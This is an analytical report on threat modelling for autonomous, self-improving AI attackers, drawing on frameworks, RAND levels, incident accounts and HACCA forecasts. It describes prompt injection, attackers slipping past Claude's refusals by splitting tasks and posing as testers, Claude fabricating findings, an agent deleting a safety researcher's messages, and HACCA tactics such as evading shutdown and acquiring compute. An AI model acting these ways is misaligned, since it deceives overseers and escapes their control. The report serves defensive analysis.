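# Threat modelling for highly autonomous, self-improving AI systems

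## What a threat model is and how security researchers build one

A threat model is a statement of what a defender wants to protect, who might attack it, what those attackers can do and reach, and which conditions the defender takes for granted. It can be a page of notes or a long formal document. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, boils it down to the attackers, their capabilities and their objectives. Two of the methods still in use date from 1999. In that year the cryptographer Bruce Schneier argued that the word "security" means little until someone also answers "Secure from whom?" and "Secure for how long?" (Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, was writing about computers, but his running example was a safe.)

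In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen practitioners reduced the work to four questions: what the team is building, what could go wrong with it, what the team will do about that, and whether the result is good enough. They prefer continuously refining a threat model to producing a single finished document. *AI Threats*, a textbook chapter on securing AI systems, gives the usual order of work. The analyst draws the boundary of the system, lists what is valuable inside it, traces how data moves, then lists possible threats and ranks them by likelihood and damage. The analyst usually marks zones of trust on the system diagram. For a simple chatbot service, the user's browser gets low trust, the gateway that checks requests gets medium trust, and the databases and AI model behind it get high trust.

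### The basic vocabulary

An asset is something worth protecting, such as the stones in a jeweller's safe. For computing, *Glossary* (Kohnfelder, Heymann and Miller, 2022) defines an asset as data, or the systems and applications that manage it.

The possible burglar is a threat actor. The public glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first defines *threat actor* as "An individual or a group posing a threat", which fits a computer program badly. A broader definition on the same page refers only to the source of a risk that can have harmful effects, so it could include a program.

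Access is what the actor can reach before the attack begins. A cleaner with a key to the back room has more access than a stranger in the street. The *attack surface* is a property of the system. NIST defines it as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or take data out. For the safe, that includes the lock, the hinges and arguably the owner, who knows the combination.

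"Vulnerability", "threat" and "risk" have different meanings, though people often use them interchangeably. A vulnerability is a weakness, such as a note of the combination taped under the desk. The definitions in NIST's *vulnerability* entry include weaknesses that something could trigger by accident as well as those that someone could exploit on purpose. A threat is a harmful thing that could happen, here the loss of the stones. The definitions in NIST's *threat* entry cover any circumstance or event with the potential to do harm through a system, so a threat need not involve malice. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) makes the same point and reserves "attack" for a malicious intruder's use of a vulnerability to bring the threat about. NIST's *risk* entry defines risk as a combination of the harm a threat would cause and the likelihood that it occurs. A broken lock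 on an empty safe is therefore a vulnerability that poses almost no risk, because there is nothing inside to steal.

### Lists, trees and catalogues

Kohnfelder and Garg wrote their paper at Microsoft, whose security task force wanted every product team to check its designs against six kinds of threat. The initials spell STRIDE:

- Spoofing: posing as another user or machine.
- Tampering: changing data without permission.
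- Repudiation: doing something forbidden and leaving no proof of who did it.
- Information disclosure: showing data to people who should not see it.
- Denial of service: making a system unusable for a time.
- Elevation of privilege: gaining more rights than the system should grant.

A team goes through its design and identifies which of the six categories apply to each part. This is quick and finds many threats, but it treats the parts one at a time. A later article, Microsoft's *Threat Modeling*, concedes that nobody can prove a whole system secure this way. Threats often appear only when engineers connect two systems and break an assumption that one of them relied on, such as that it would never be exposed to the internet. The 1999 paper already contained such assumptions. Kohnfelder and Garg noted that software designers typically took physical security for granted, and that a product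 could do very little against an administrator who turned against the company. An AI agent with wide permissions is in much the same position as that administrator.

Attack trees begin with what the attacker wants. Schneier put the goal at the top, the ways of reaching it below, and the ways of achieving each of those further down. Some branches are alternatives (OR nodes): a burglar can pick the lock, cut the safe open or learn the combination. Others need every step to succeed (AND nodes). To overhear the combination, the burglar must listen in and must also get the owner to say it aloud. The analyst estimates a cost for each lowest branch and works upwards:

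- cost of an OR node = the cost of its cheapest child
- cost of an AND node = the sum of the costs of its children

In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person better, so that the bribe rises to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the attacker can threaten the person for that amount instead. Making one attack more expensive therefore helps only until another becomes the cheapest. Schneier added that an analyst has to match the tree to the attacker, since attackers differ in skill, access, money and aversion to risk. For example, organised criminals will pay for expensive attacks and risk prison, while bored graduate students generally will not resort to bribery.

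MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, took a more empirical approach with ATT&CK, a catalogue of what intruders do. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the project began in 2013 as a record of how advanced persistent threats (skilled groups, often state-backed, that run long covert campaigns) behaved on companies' Windows networks. A "tactic" is the intruder's aim at a given moment, such as obtaining passwords, and a "technique" is a way of achieving it. An intrusion may skip several tactics, and they have no set order, unlike the phases of the older Cyber Kill Chain from the defence company Lockheed Martin. Describing the tactics as stages of an intrusion, as people often do, is therefore only roughly right.

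The April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 222 techniques for company networks in the ATT&CK catalogue and splits the long-standing tactic of evading defences into two, staying hidden and disabling the defences. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics and 227 techniques. It adds techniques that use AI or focus on it, along with an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. MITRE updates the catalogue with a delay because it draws mainly on published reports of real incidents, with some research on techniques close to what attackers already use. ATT&CK is therefore strong evidence of what human intruders have done but a weak guide to what nobody has yet tried. A sister catalogue, ATLAS, applies the same format to attacks on AI systems.

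### What an AI agent consists of

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in connected layers. An input such as a typed question passes through the layers and comes out as an answer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to what the developer wants. Rescorla puts the cost of a first training run in the tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, while later adjustment is fairly cheap. The weights are an obvious asset to steal because anyone with a copy can run and retrain the model. Customers of a closed model send requests to the developer's computers and never see the weights, whereas anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.

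An agent is a model connected to tools and memory so that it can carry out a task over many steps. The software around the model is its scaffolding (Rescorla's term is "agent wrapper"). The scaffolding sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. To use a tool, the model produces structured text that names it. The scaffolding reads this text, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, often without notifying the user. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer.

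The model only produces text, and the scaffolding acts on the world. Defenders can restrict the agent at the scaffolding, or run the whole agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep its actions from reaching other systems. This design has a serious weakness because the model receives the user's instructions and any documents the agent opens as a single stream of text, so a stranger's document can contain words that the model treats as instructions. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and Rescorla reports that nobody knows how to prevent it reliably.

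### Describing an attacker on an agent

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers on attacks against agents and ways to defend them, and describes an attacker along four dimensions.

| Dimension | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Position | External: can only place content where the agent may find it. Semi-trusted: has legitimate but limited access, like an ordinary user. Supply chain: can corrupt the models, tools or software on which the agent depends. |
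| Knowledge | Black-box: sees inputs and outputs only. Gray-box: knows the design but not the weights. White-box: has full access. |
| Goal | Confidentiality: take private data. Integrity: change what the agent does. Availability: stop it working. |
| Persistence | One-shot: a single interaction. Persistent: a campaign over many sessions. |

Persistence matters more for agents than for simple chatbots because agents keep memories. An attacker can plant something in an agent's memory in one session that takes effect weeks later in another, so neither session contains evidence of both the planting and the effect. Attacks hidden in the weights can stay inactive even longer. Chu finds that researchers have mostly studied fast attacks. Slow attacks on groups of agents, their supply chains and their governance account for 9 of the 144 places the papers occupy on the survey's grid. Chu sorted the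 papers without a second reader, so the exact count is uncertain, but the share stays below 9% when the sorting varies.

None of the four dimensions covers how fast an attacker works or how many copies of it can work at once. This hardly matters for human attackers, because their speed and numbers stay within familiar limits.

### A coding agent, worked through

The table below gives an example of a short threat model for a hypothetical company that uses an agent to write and repair its software. The agent has access to the repositories where the company keeps its source code. The right-hand column marks the lines that assume a human attacker with limited time and attention.

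| Part | What the company writes | Human limits assumed? |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | The source code, the passwords and keys stored near it, and the soundness of the software that customers receive | No |
| Threat actors | Criminals after money, a competitor's spy, an angry employee | Yes: all are people, with one working day each |
| Access | Outsiders can post bug reports and publish code packages that the agent reads; employees can instruct it directly | No |
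| Attack surface | Everything the agent reads and every tool it can call | No |
| Known vulnerability | The agent may follow instructions hidden in a document | No |
| Effort | An intruder would need months to find a flaw in so much code, so old and obscure files rank low | Yes: reading speed |
| Deterrence | A thief gives up once the work costs more than the code would fetch, or once arrest looks likely | Yes: the price of labour, and fear |
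| Detection | Staff read the logs each morning, and nobody gets far in one night | Yes: pace |
| Review | An engineer approves every change, and nobody could submit enough bad ones to wear the engineer out | Yes: stamina |
| The agent itself | It stays in its sandbox and does harm only if a person misleads it | Partly: a human attacker, but no limit on time |

The marked lines largely determine which threats the company can ignore. Schneier's arithmetic shows this, here with invented prices. Suppose there are only two ways to steal the source code. The first is to bribe an employee, which costs $30,000. The second is an AND node that costs $50,000, because the attacker must pay for 400 hours of skilled reading at $100 an hour to find a flaw and then spend $10,000 to exploit it. The bribe is cheaper, so the company sensibly spends its budget on making its staff harder to bribe. If software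 can do the reading for $4,000, the second route falls to $14,000, and further spending on staff loyalty no longer raises the cost of the theft.

Some of the marked lines are still true. Someone has to pay for the computing, and the person who starts the software can still go to prison. The company can also have software read its logs all night. Rescorla judges that AI currently favours attackers over defenders and may do so for some time, though the balance could shift. But the usual measures of attackers assume human limits. RAND's widely used scale (OC1 to OC5), for instance, measures an operation by its people, time and budget.

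### Tool, target and attacker

An AI system can appear in a threat model in three roles. It is a tool when a person uses it against somebody else, for example to write malicious software or send deceptive messages in bulk. The Mexican breach in ATT&CK is an example. Developers train their models to refuse such requests and filter inputs and outputs. With an open-weight model, the user can leave out the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing.

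The system is a target when someone attacks it, for example by stealing its weights or corrupting its training data. Rescorla cites work by Souly and colleagues in which only 250 planted examples were enough for a successful attack on the training data. Often the system is both the target and the means of attack in the same incident. An outsider who hides instructions in a bug report can attack a company's coding agent and then use it to copy the company's code.

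The system is the attacker when it starts the harmful action and no malicious person is behind it. The older vocabulary doesn't fit this case well. Rescorla classes misbehaviour without a malicious party as a matter of safety, not security, and mentions an agent that tried to delete all the messages of a Meta employee who worked on AI safety. Most people would call that a malfunction. Analysts who model an AI system as an attacker go further and suppose that it might work around its controls as a rogue employee would, then check whether the controls would hold. They can do this without deciding whether the system has motives.

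Existing frameworks mostly cover one or two of these roles. Chu's survey leaves out the misuse of AI by people. *AI Threats* describes attackers as people and sometimes "AI directed by people", so it excludes a system that acts on its own.

A threat model for highly autonomous, self-improving AI systems replaces the human limits in the coding-agent table with three other assumptions. The first, high autonomy, is that the system can run a long operation without a person directing it. This mainly affects the table's lines on detection and review. The second, self-improvement, is that the system can raise its own abilities or help build a more capable successor, so an estimate of effort may be badly wrong within months. The third, adversarial use, is that somebody, or the system itself, uses those abilities against the people defending the asset. Each assumption needs its own evidence, since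 an agent might work alone for a week without becoming more capable, and a self-improving system might never leave the laboratory that built it.

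## Which people and organisations might use such a system to attack

The threat from an AI system depends heavily on who is using it. A thief after money will usually leave a well-defended company alone and look for an easier target, but an intelligence service that wants that company's designs will keep trying, perhaps for years. Besides the software, analysts therefore describe what the attackers want, what restrains them and how they would get the system.

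### RAND's five levels

The usual scale for comparing attackers comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, a non-profit research organisation in the United States. The scale divides cyber operations into five levels of operational capacity.

| Level | Typical operation | Staff | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | An amateur's attempt | 1 | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | A professional looking for easy openings | 1 | Up to $10,000 |
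| OC3 | A crime syndicate such as Conti or REvil, or an insider | Up to 10 | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | A standard operation by a capable state, such as Iran, North Korea or various US allies | Up to 100 | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | A top-priority operation by the United States, China or Russia | Up to 1,000 | Up to $1 billion |

The time available grows as well, from several days at OC1 and several weeks at OC2 to months at OC3 and years at OC5.

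RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report and calls the levels a simplification. Each level combines funding, skill, staff, infrastructure and existing access, so very different attackers can share one. OC3, for example, covers ransomware gangs, terrorists and individual angry employees. The experts also agreed much more about what attackers can do at OC1 to OC3 than at OC4 and OC5. Many of those who worked in national security told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states, so there is less evidence for the top levels. The budgets can also mislead, because a state that already has the tools and infrastructure pays far less for one more attack than if it started from scratch.

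AI makes the staff column harder to use, because a defender can no longer work out an attacker's level by counting people. RAND defines the levels by comparison, so an OC5 operation is one roughly as capable as 1,000 leading experts with up to $1 billion to spend. One person whose software did the work of ten experienced hackers for several months would therefore be running an OC3 operation, the minimum level for what researchers call a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA). RAND nevertheless kept the five levels in a later report on protecting research ideas, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*.

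### What different attackers want

States have the widest range of aims. They spy, plant hidden access in a rival's networks for use in a crisis, and occasionally sabotage. North Korean hackers also steal, and took more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. An autonomous system appeals to all of these states because most of a cyber campaign is preparation, which needs a lot of skilled labour. The main restraint is fear of retaliation, especially if an attack spreads further than planned. Stuxnet, a malicious program aimed at Iranian nuclear facilities, spread to computers in several other countries.

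Formal rules restrain states less, at least in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026) cites a Defense Department information centre that knew of no official guidance specifically on AI agents. Congress has since told the department to set up a committee on advanced AI, which must report by the end of January 2027.

A leading state can train its own models, steal the weights of a better one, run an open-weight model or pay for a commercial service under a false identity. SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* (2026) describes state-backed Iranian groups that used commercial models such as Google's Gemini to research targets and deceive people. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports that Google found evidence of a China-linked group building its own automated attack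 tool, most likely for spying.

Contractors work for states but also for themselves. Members of APT41, a hacking group affiliated with the Chinese state, also attacked video game companies for personal profit. Customers of the spyware company NSO Group used its product against journalists and activists. Contractors have some reason for restraint because they need to keep their clients and stay off sanctions lists, but governments supervise them less closely than their own staff and often hire them to be able to deny involvement. A contractor could receive an autonomous system from its client or build one for sale, and might skimp on safeguards.

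Criminals want money, and most don't care which victim pays. They worry about costs and arrest. They rarely need to develop anything, because free tools and stolen accounts are available. Some break into a company's cloud account and run AI models at its expense. OKDIARIO's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* (2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's incident response division, dealt with several such cases in 2026, with fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and up to $1 million in the worst cases. The thieves resell the access for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill). The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* says that attackers steal access when buying it is too expensive. High prices therefore keep fewer criminals from using frontier models than one might expect.

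Terrorist groups want disruption and fear, and sometimes money for physical attacks. Political hackers may want to delete data or take services offline. Neither cares much about profit, so making an attack unprofitable does little to deter them. Lack of skill has limited them more, and an autonomous system could remove that obstacle if they obtained one through open weights or from a criminal seller. The evidence for this threat is much weaker than for states and criminals, and none of the incidents described below involved a terrorist group.

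Security firms break into their clients' networks, with permission and for a fee, to find weaknesses that the clients can then repair. This is called penetration testing, and companies such as XBOW and RunSybil now use AI agents for it. Contracts and the law restrain the firms, but other people can get hold of their tools. Criminals and state-backed groups have repeatedly abused Cobalt Strike, a commercial penetration testing product. Anyone can download open-source tools. ETV Bharat reports that criminals and suspected Chinese spies have tried out several free AI penetration testing tools, including ARTEX, CAIRN and PentAGI, during real break-ins. In an alert of 13 November 2026, the FBI warned that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August and said that it lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets at once.

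Different kinds of attacker used to be fairly easy to tell apart by skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of its Claude models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop's (2026) summary, AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers had over lone criminals. The report's cases include a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw).

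Anthropic compared activity from 832 accounts it had banned with MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* reports that the old ways of separating high-risk from low-risk attackers were failing, because AI can link many parts of an attack. All 13,873 observations of malicious activity fitted existing categories, but the catalogue had no entry for the behaviour that set the most dangerous users apart, such as having AI direct a whole attack and change course in real time. Anthropic included only accounts on which it had enough detail, so they may not be typical.

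### What kind of help the system gives

An expert and a beginner gain different things from the same model. Irregular's *Threat Models* (2024) shows this in a grid, with the attacker's existing expertise in the rows and three kinds of help in the columns: more skill, more scale, and tools made by a third party. (Irregular, also known as Pattern Labs, is a security company, and one of its staff co-wrote RAND's report.) The table below paraphrases the cells.

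| Attacker | More skill | More scale | Third-party tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-technical person | Can do harm once inside a system | Learns that cyberattack is an option | Gets today's best capabilities |
| Technical non-expert | Can run an attack from start to finish | Learns that cyberattack is an option | Automated attack tool |
| Niche expert, such as a crime group | Can attack well-defended targets | Can scale up crime, including tailored deceptive messages | Automated attack tool |
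| Cybersecurity expert | Can run a long covert campaign | Can find and rank targets | Automated attack tool |
| State | Truly new kinds of attack | Massive growth in covert campaigns | Automated attack tool |
| The AI model itself | Self-improvement | Copies itself without help | (empty) |

The grid is useful because it splits the question "does this model help attackers?" into about fifteen smaller ones. A company that tests only whether its model can invent new kinds of attack might conclude that the model is harmless, even if it would let a technical non-expert run a complete attack. However, Irregular gives no probabilities, and the cells are possibilities it thinks are worth checking.

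The evidence since 2024 is uneven across the grid. The FBI's warning about ARTEX belongs in the right-hand column, where a skilled programmer builds something that unskilled people can use. The scale column also has good support. Much less public evidence supports the cell about truly new kinds of attack. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told reporters in November 2026 that attackers were exploiting unfixed problems faster and on a larger scale, but not with groundbreaking methods (Mancini, 2026, in *Google*).

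### The case for treating military agents separately

Most discussion of AI in cyberattacks concerns spying and crime. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that agents built for armed forces are a distinct danger because of what states want from them.

Criminals would use an agent to get money, while a military would more likely build one to attack electricity, fuel and water supplies, because the threat of civilian deaths gives a state power over its rivals. Some states might also want what Dubber and Lazar call a "cyber dead hand", an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys the government or cuts the country off from the internet. This would appeal most to smaller states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Both motives encourage states to deploy agents before they have finished testing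 them.

Dubber and Lazar also argue that a robot weapon that escapes its operators soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, so the damage resembles an industrial accident, whereas software needs neither and can copy itself. In their view, AI safety researchers have missed this because they concentrate on superintelligence, while ethicists who study military AI concentrate on physical weapons.

The argument about supply is weaker than the one about motives, because a large model also depends on supplies that defenders can cut off, namely specialised chips, electricity and a network connection. To stay running, an escaped agent would have to keep stealing or renting computers, which is difficult to do unnoticed.

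Dubber and Lazar also argue that such an agent is feasible. They take the seven steps of Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain and find an existing AI tool or experiment for each. They admit that the last step, deciding what to do inside the target and doing it, is the weakest, and that nobody has publicly shown a fully autonomous military agent in use. They think the remaining work is mostly joining the parts together. That may understate the difficulty, because the attack fails if any step fails. If each of the seven steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, the attack would work only about 21% of the time (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21).

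### Why a system that often fails can still matter

A 21% success rate would be hopeless in a lift or an aircraft, but an attacker can simply try again. What matters is the expected cost per success:

expected cost per success = total cost ÷ number of successes

Suppose an attempt costs $20 and works 5% of the time. A hundred attempts cost $2,000 and produce about five successes, so each success costs $400. If a skilled person would charge $5,000 for the same result, the unreliable system is more than twelve times cheaper. (The prices here are invented.)

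Repeated attempts also raise the chance of getting in at least once. With a success rate of p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5%, that chance is 64% after 20 attempts and 95% after 60. RAND estimates the chance that a single operation succeeds, and it also cautions that repeated attempts raise the overall chance.

The reasoning breaks down when a failure alerts the defender. Suppose each failed attempt has a 20% chance of being noticed, after which the defender shuts the attacker out for good. The chance of ever getting into that target is then

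0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 21%

instead of near certainty. Curiously, the average cost per success is still $400, because the attacker also stops spending money on targets that have shut it out. A criminal with thousands of possible victims therefore loses very little, unless the victims warn each other. A spy who needs one particular target has lost about four chances in five.

Getting caught can also be expensive. If each alert costs the attacker $5,000 in closed accounts and unusable tools, the cost per success rises from $400 to $19,400. Attackers who fear arrest or military retaliation may have much more to lose.

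Attempts may not be independent. A 5% success rate could mean that one company in twenty has a certain flaw and the other nineteen do not, in which case sixty attempts on one of the nineteen would all fail. Someone also has to check which attempts worked. If the system reports three false successes for every real one, and each report costs $50 to check, the cost per real success rises from $400 to $600.

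### The espionage campaign of 2025

False successes were a problem in the best-known case. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group but does not publish the evidence for this. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, which is roughly one target in seven if a handful means four or five.

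The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the campaign into small tasks that each looked harmless on their own. Their software assigned these tasks to several copies of Claude, tracked progress and combined the results. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source software.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity. At its peak the AI made several requests per second, which no human could do. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from research to a break-in. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes.

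Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity and banned the accounts as it identified them over the next ten days. Anyone who attacks through a commercial model risks alerting its provider as well as the victim.

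Outside experts were divided over Anthropic's report. Digitpatrox's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise (technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders can look for). Some critics called the report made up. The critics in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* thought Anthropic had probably played down the human role, and some suspected a marketing motive. The Congressional Research Service also notes that some researchers question how successful and autonomous the campaign was.

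The objection about missing traces is the most serious, because only Anthropic saw most of the events. Its request logs are good evidence of how much work the model did, but the model's share of the work doesn't show how many of the decisions it made. A person could spend only ten minutes picking the target and approving the break-in, and still determine most of what happens.

### Google's report of November 2026

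Fourteen months after that campaign first came to light, Google described a system that found and exploited flaws without a person approving each step. The system, a set of cooperating agents called exploit_agent, is the main example in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November. Google's analysts found the agents on a server that their operator had left exposed to the internet.

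Kumari reports in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* that the system watched for software updates, worked out which flaws they repaired, and wrote and launched attacks on those flaws. It used both commercial models and models running on the operator's own machines, so a provider could not have stopped it by closing an account. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. OKDIARIO adds that the server held data stolen from victims, which is good evidence that the system did more than run tests.

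Google's publicity went further than its findings. Its short post *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* also promotes a Google security product. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* notes that Google's report distinguishes automating some steps of an intrusion from a fully autonomous one. Mancini reports that Google places current attacks at "Stage 5", where AI carries out several steps but at least one human operator is still involved. Google also found that these tools give up stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to detect. By the arithmetic above, they suit criminals with many possible victims better than spies with a single target.

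The report also contains figures on zero-days, which are flaws unknown to those who could fix them. According to OKDIARIO, attackers exploited 8 a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August 2026. This fits the idea that AI has made flaws easier to find, but the figures do not show who or what found them, and one month is a small sample. Google expects attacks with almost no human involvement within one to three months of the report, so it should be clear by mid-February 2027 whether the forecast was right.

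### The Binance theft

The largest theft of the period depended much less on the attackers' AI. On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange. The next day, analysts quoted in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) said they had seen no sign that AI played a part.

Binance published a preliminary account of the attack on 3 November. According to Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* (2026), the operation began in June, when an employee downloaded doctored software. Binance noticed, but the attackers had already learned which employees worked on its cryptocurrency wallets. In September they lured another developer into a fake job interview and gained control of his work computer. On 20 October they used that computer and one of Binance's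 internal AI tools to reach two more engineers' machines. Nine days later they got into the service that approves transfers and emptied wallets within minutes.

On 31 October, the FBI blamed North Korean hackers for the Binance theft. *Cyber Heist*, by Yaffe-Bellany and Volz, reports that two firms that trace cryptocurrency, Chainalysis and TRM Labs, had reached the same conclusion. Chainalysis also saw thousands of transfers in a short time, which suggested that the thieves had automated their money laundering, though ordinary software can do that. North Korea denied involvement, according to Dir.bg's *Фалшив AI инструмент помогнал за рекордната кражба от Binance*.

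Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the hijacked AI tool was the only new element. The fake recruiter, the malicious file and the reused passwords were all familiar, and "None of it required a model". Segal was commenting on Binance's account from outside, and his company sells a product that detects suspicious activity in video calls, but his reading fits the published timeline. On his reading, a threat model that covers only the AI attackers have would have missed the one part of this attack that involved AI.

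Binance says it stopped 57 earlier attacks with suspected links to North Korea, according to Dir.bg. If all 58 operations came from the same state and each cost $10 million, the most RAND allows for OC4, the total would be $580 million. Binance reports that about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets has been frozen or intercepted, which leaves the thieves with up to $3.5 billion, or six times that hypothetical cost.

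## What "highly autonomous" means and how close systems are to it

The thieves who robbed Binance had to pursue one aim for about five months and find another way in after the company noticed their first attempt. To do this alone, an AI system would need both hacking skill and a high degree of autonomy. Autonomy here means how much of a task a system completes without a person choosing its next step, approving its actions, correcting its mistakes or providing more resources when it runs out.

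### Autonomy, skill, speed and scale

Autonomy is easy to confuse with three other properties. A system can have any one of the four without the rest:

- Autonomy: a program that checks once a night whether a website still works, and runs unattended for ten years.
- Skill: a model that answers a hard question about cryptography as well as an expert would, then does nothing until someone types again.
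- Speed: a program that sorts a million log entries in a second when an engineer presses a key.
- Scale: ten thousand hijacked webcams that all request the same web page when their controller tells them to.

Skill, speed, scale and autonomy each change a threat model differently. Skill determines which targets an attacker can get into, speed cuts the time defenders have to react, and scale raises the number of victims. Autonomy removes the people whose salaries, working hours and fear of arrest would otherwise limit the operation. The 2025 espionage campaign was very fast but only partly autonomous, because people still chose the targets and approved the break-ins.

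Outside hacking, systems can already combine all four for more than a week. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 helper agents around the clock for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop. This was a single demonstration by the company that sells the model, and nobody was trying to stop the agents.

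### The definition of a HACCA

Ee, Rosen and colleagues give the most detailed definition of a highly autonomous attacker in *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, published in March 2026 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. A highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA) can start and complete a sustained cyber operation without human supervision. It must do so at level OC3 or above on RAND's scale, which means matching about ten experienced hackers over several months.

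Ee and colleagues give two reasons for setting the threshold at OC3. First, attackers below OC3 mostly exploit whatever openings they find, while those at OC3 can run a planned campaign for months and seriously damage a well-defended target. Their example is the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline company. Second, operations at OC3 start to be useful to states, for instance to spy on an important target or secure access in advance for a future conflict.

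A HACCA needs two sets of capabilities. The offensive set covers breaking into well-defended networks in many stages and staying inside for weeks or longer. The operational set covers everything that keeps the attacker itself running. Ee and colleagues divide a HACCA's operations into five tactics:

1. Establish and maintain infrastructure: set up and run the computers and software it depends on.
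2. Coordinate, command and control: keep many copies working on one plan.
3. Acquire computing power and money: obtain enough of both to continue and grow.
4. Evade detection and shutdown: avoid discovery, and survive attempts to switch it off.
5. Adapt and improve: become more capable as the defences change.

A person can do some of this work for the system, such as renting its computers or restarting it after a shutdown, so an attacker with human helpers can be dangerous well before a true HACCA exists. But each such act may lead investigators back to that person, so Ee and colleagues think attackers might prefer a more autonomous system even when they don't need one.

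### Time horizons

To estimate when a HACCA might be possible, Ee and colleagues use time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, developed the measure for software work. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and times them. It then runs an AI agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the human time. The curve can be written as

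p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

A time horizon of eight hours refers to the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes people, not to how long the agent can run. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. A thousand separate one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could share them out. A long task in METR's sense is more like repairing a complicated system in which each repair reveals the next fault. The measure therefore reflects both skill and one part of autonomy, the ability to keep a long chain of work on course. It doesn't cover whether the agent has the money, computers or permission it needs.

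A model's success rate on individual tasks near its 50% horizon can be far from 50%. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third. Retrying would help an attacker only with the remaining third.

### The forecast of 2028 to 2030

Ee and colleagues set the target at a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person one working month, which they counted as 192 hours (24 eight-hour days). Single steps in an intrusion take human attackers much less time. The security industry averages they collected range from 48 minutes to move from the first computer to a second, to about four days to get from break-in to ransomware. Whole campaigns last months or years, though much of that time is spent waiting.

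If the time horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the forecast needs only two lines:

- number of doublings = log₂(target ÷ current horizon)
- waiting time = number of doublings × doubling time

The software estimate starts from METR's time horizon for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025: 6 hours 34 minutes. Reaching 192 hours would require an increase of about 29 times, or 4.9 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that would take 34 months, until the last quarter of 2028. The estimate uses software work as a stand-in for the operational capabilities.

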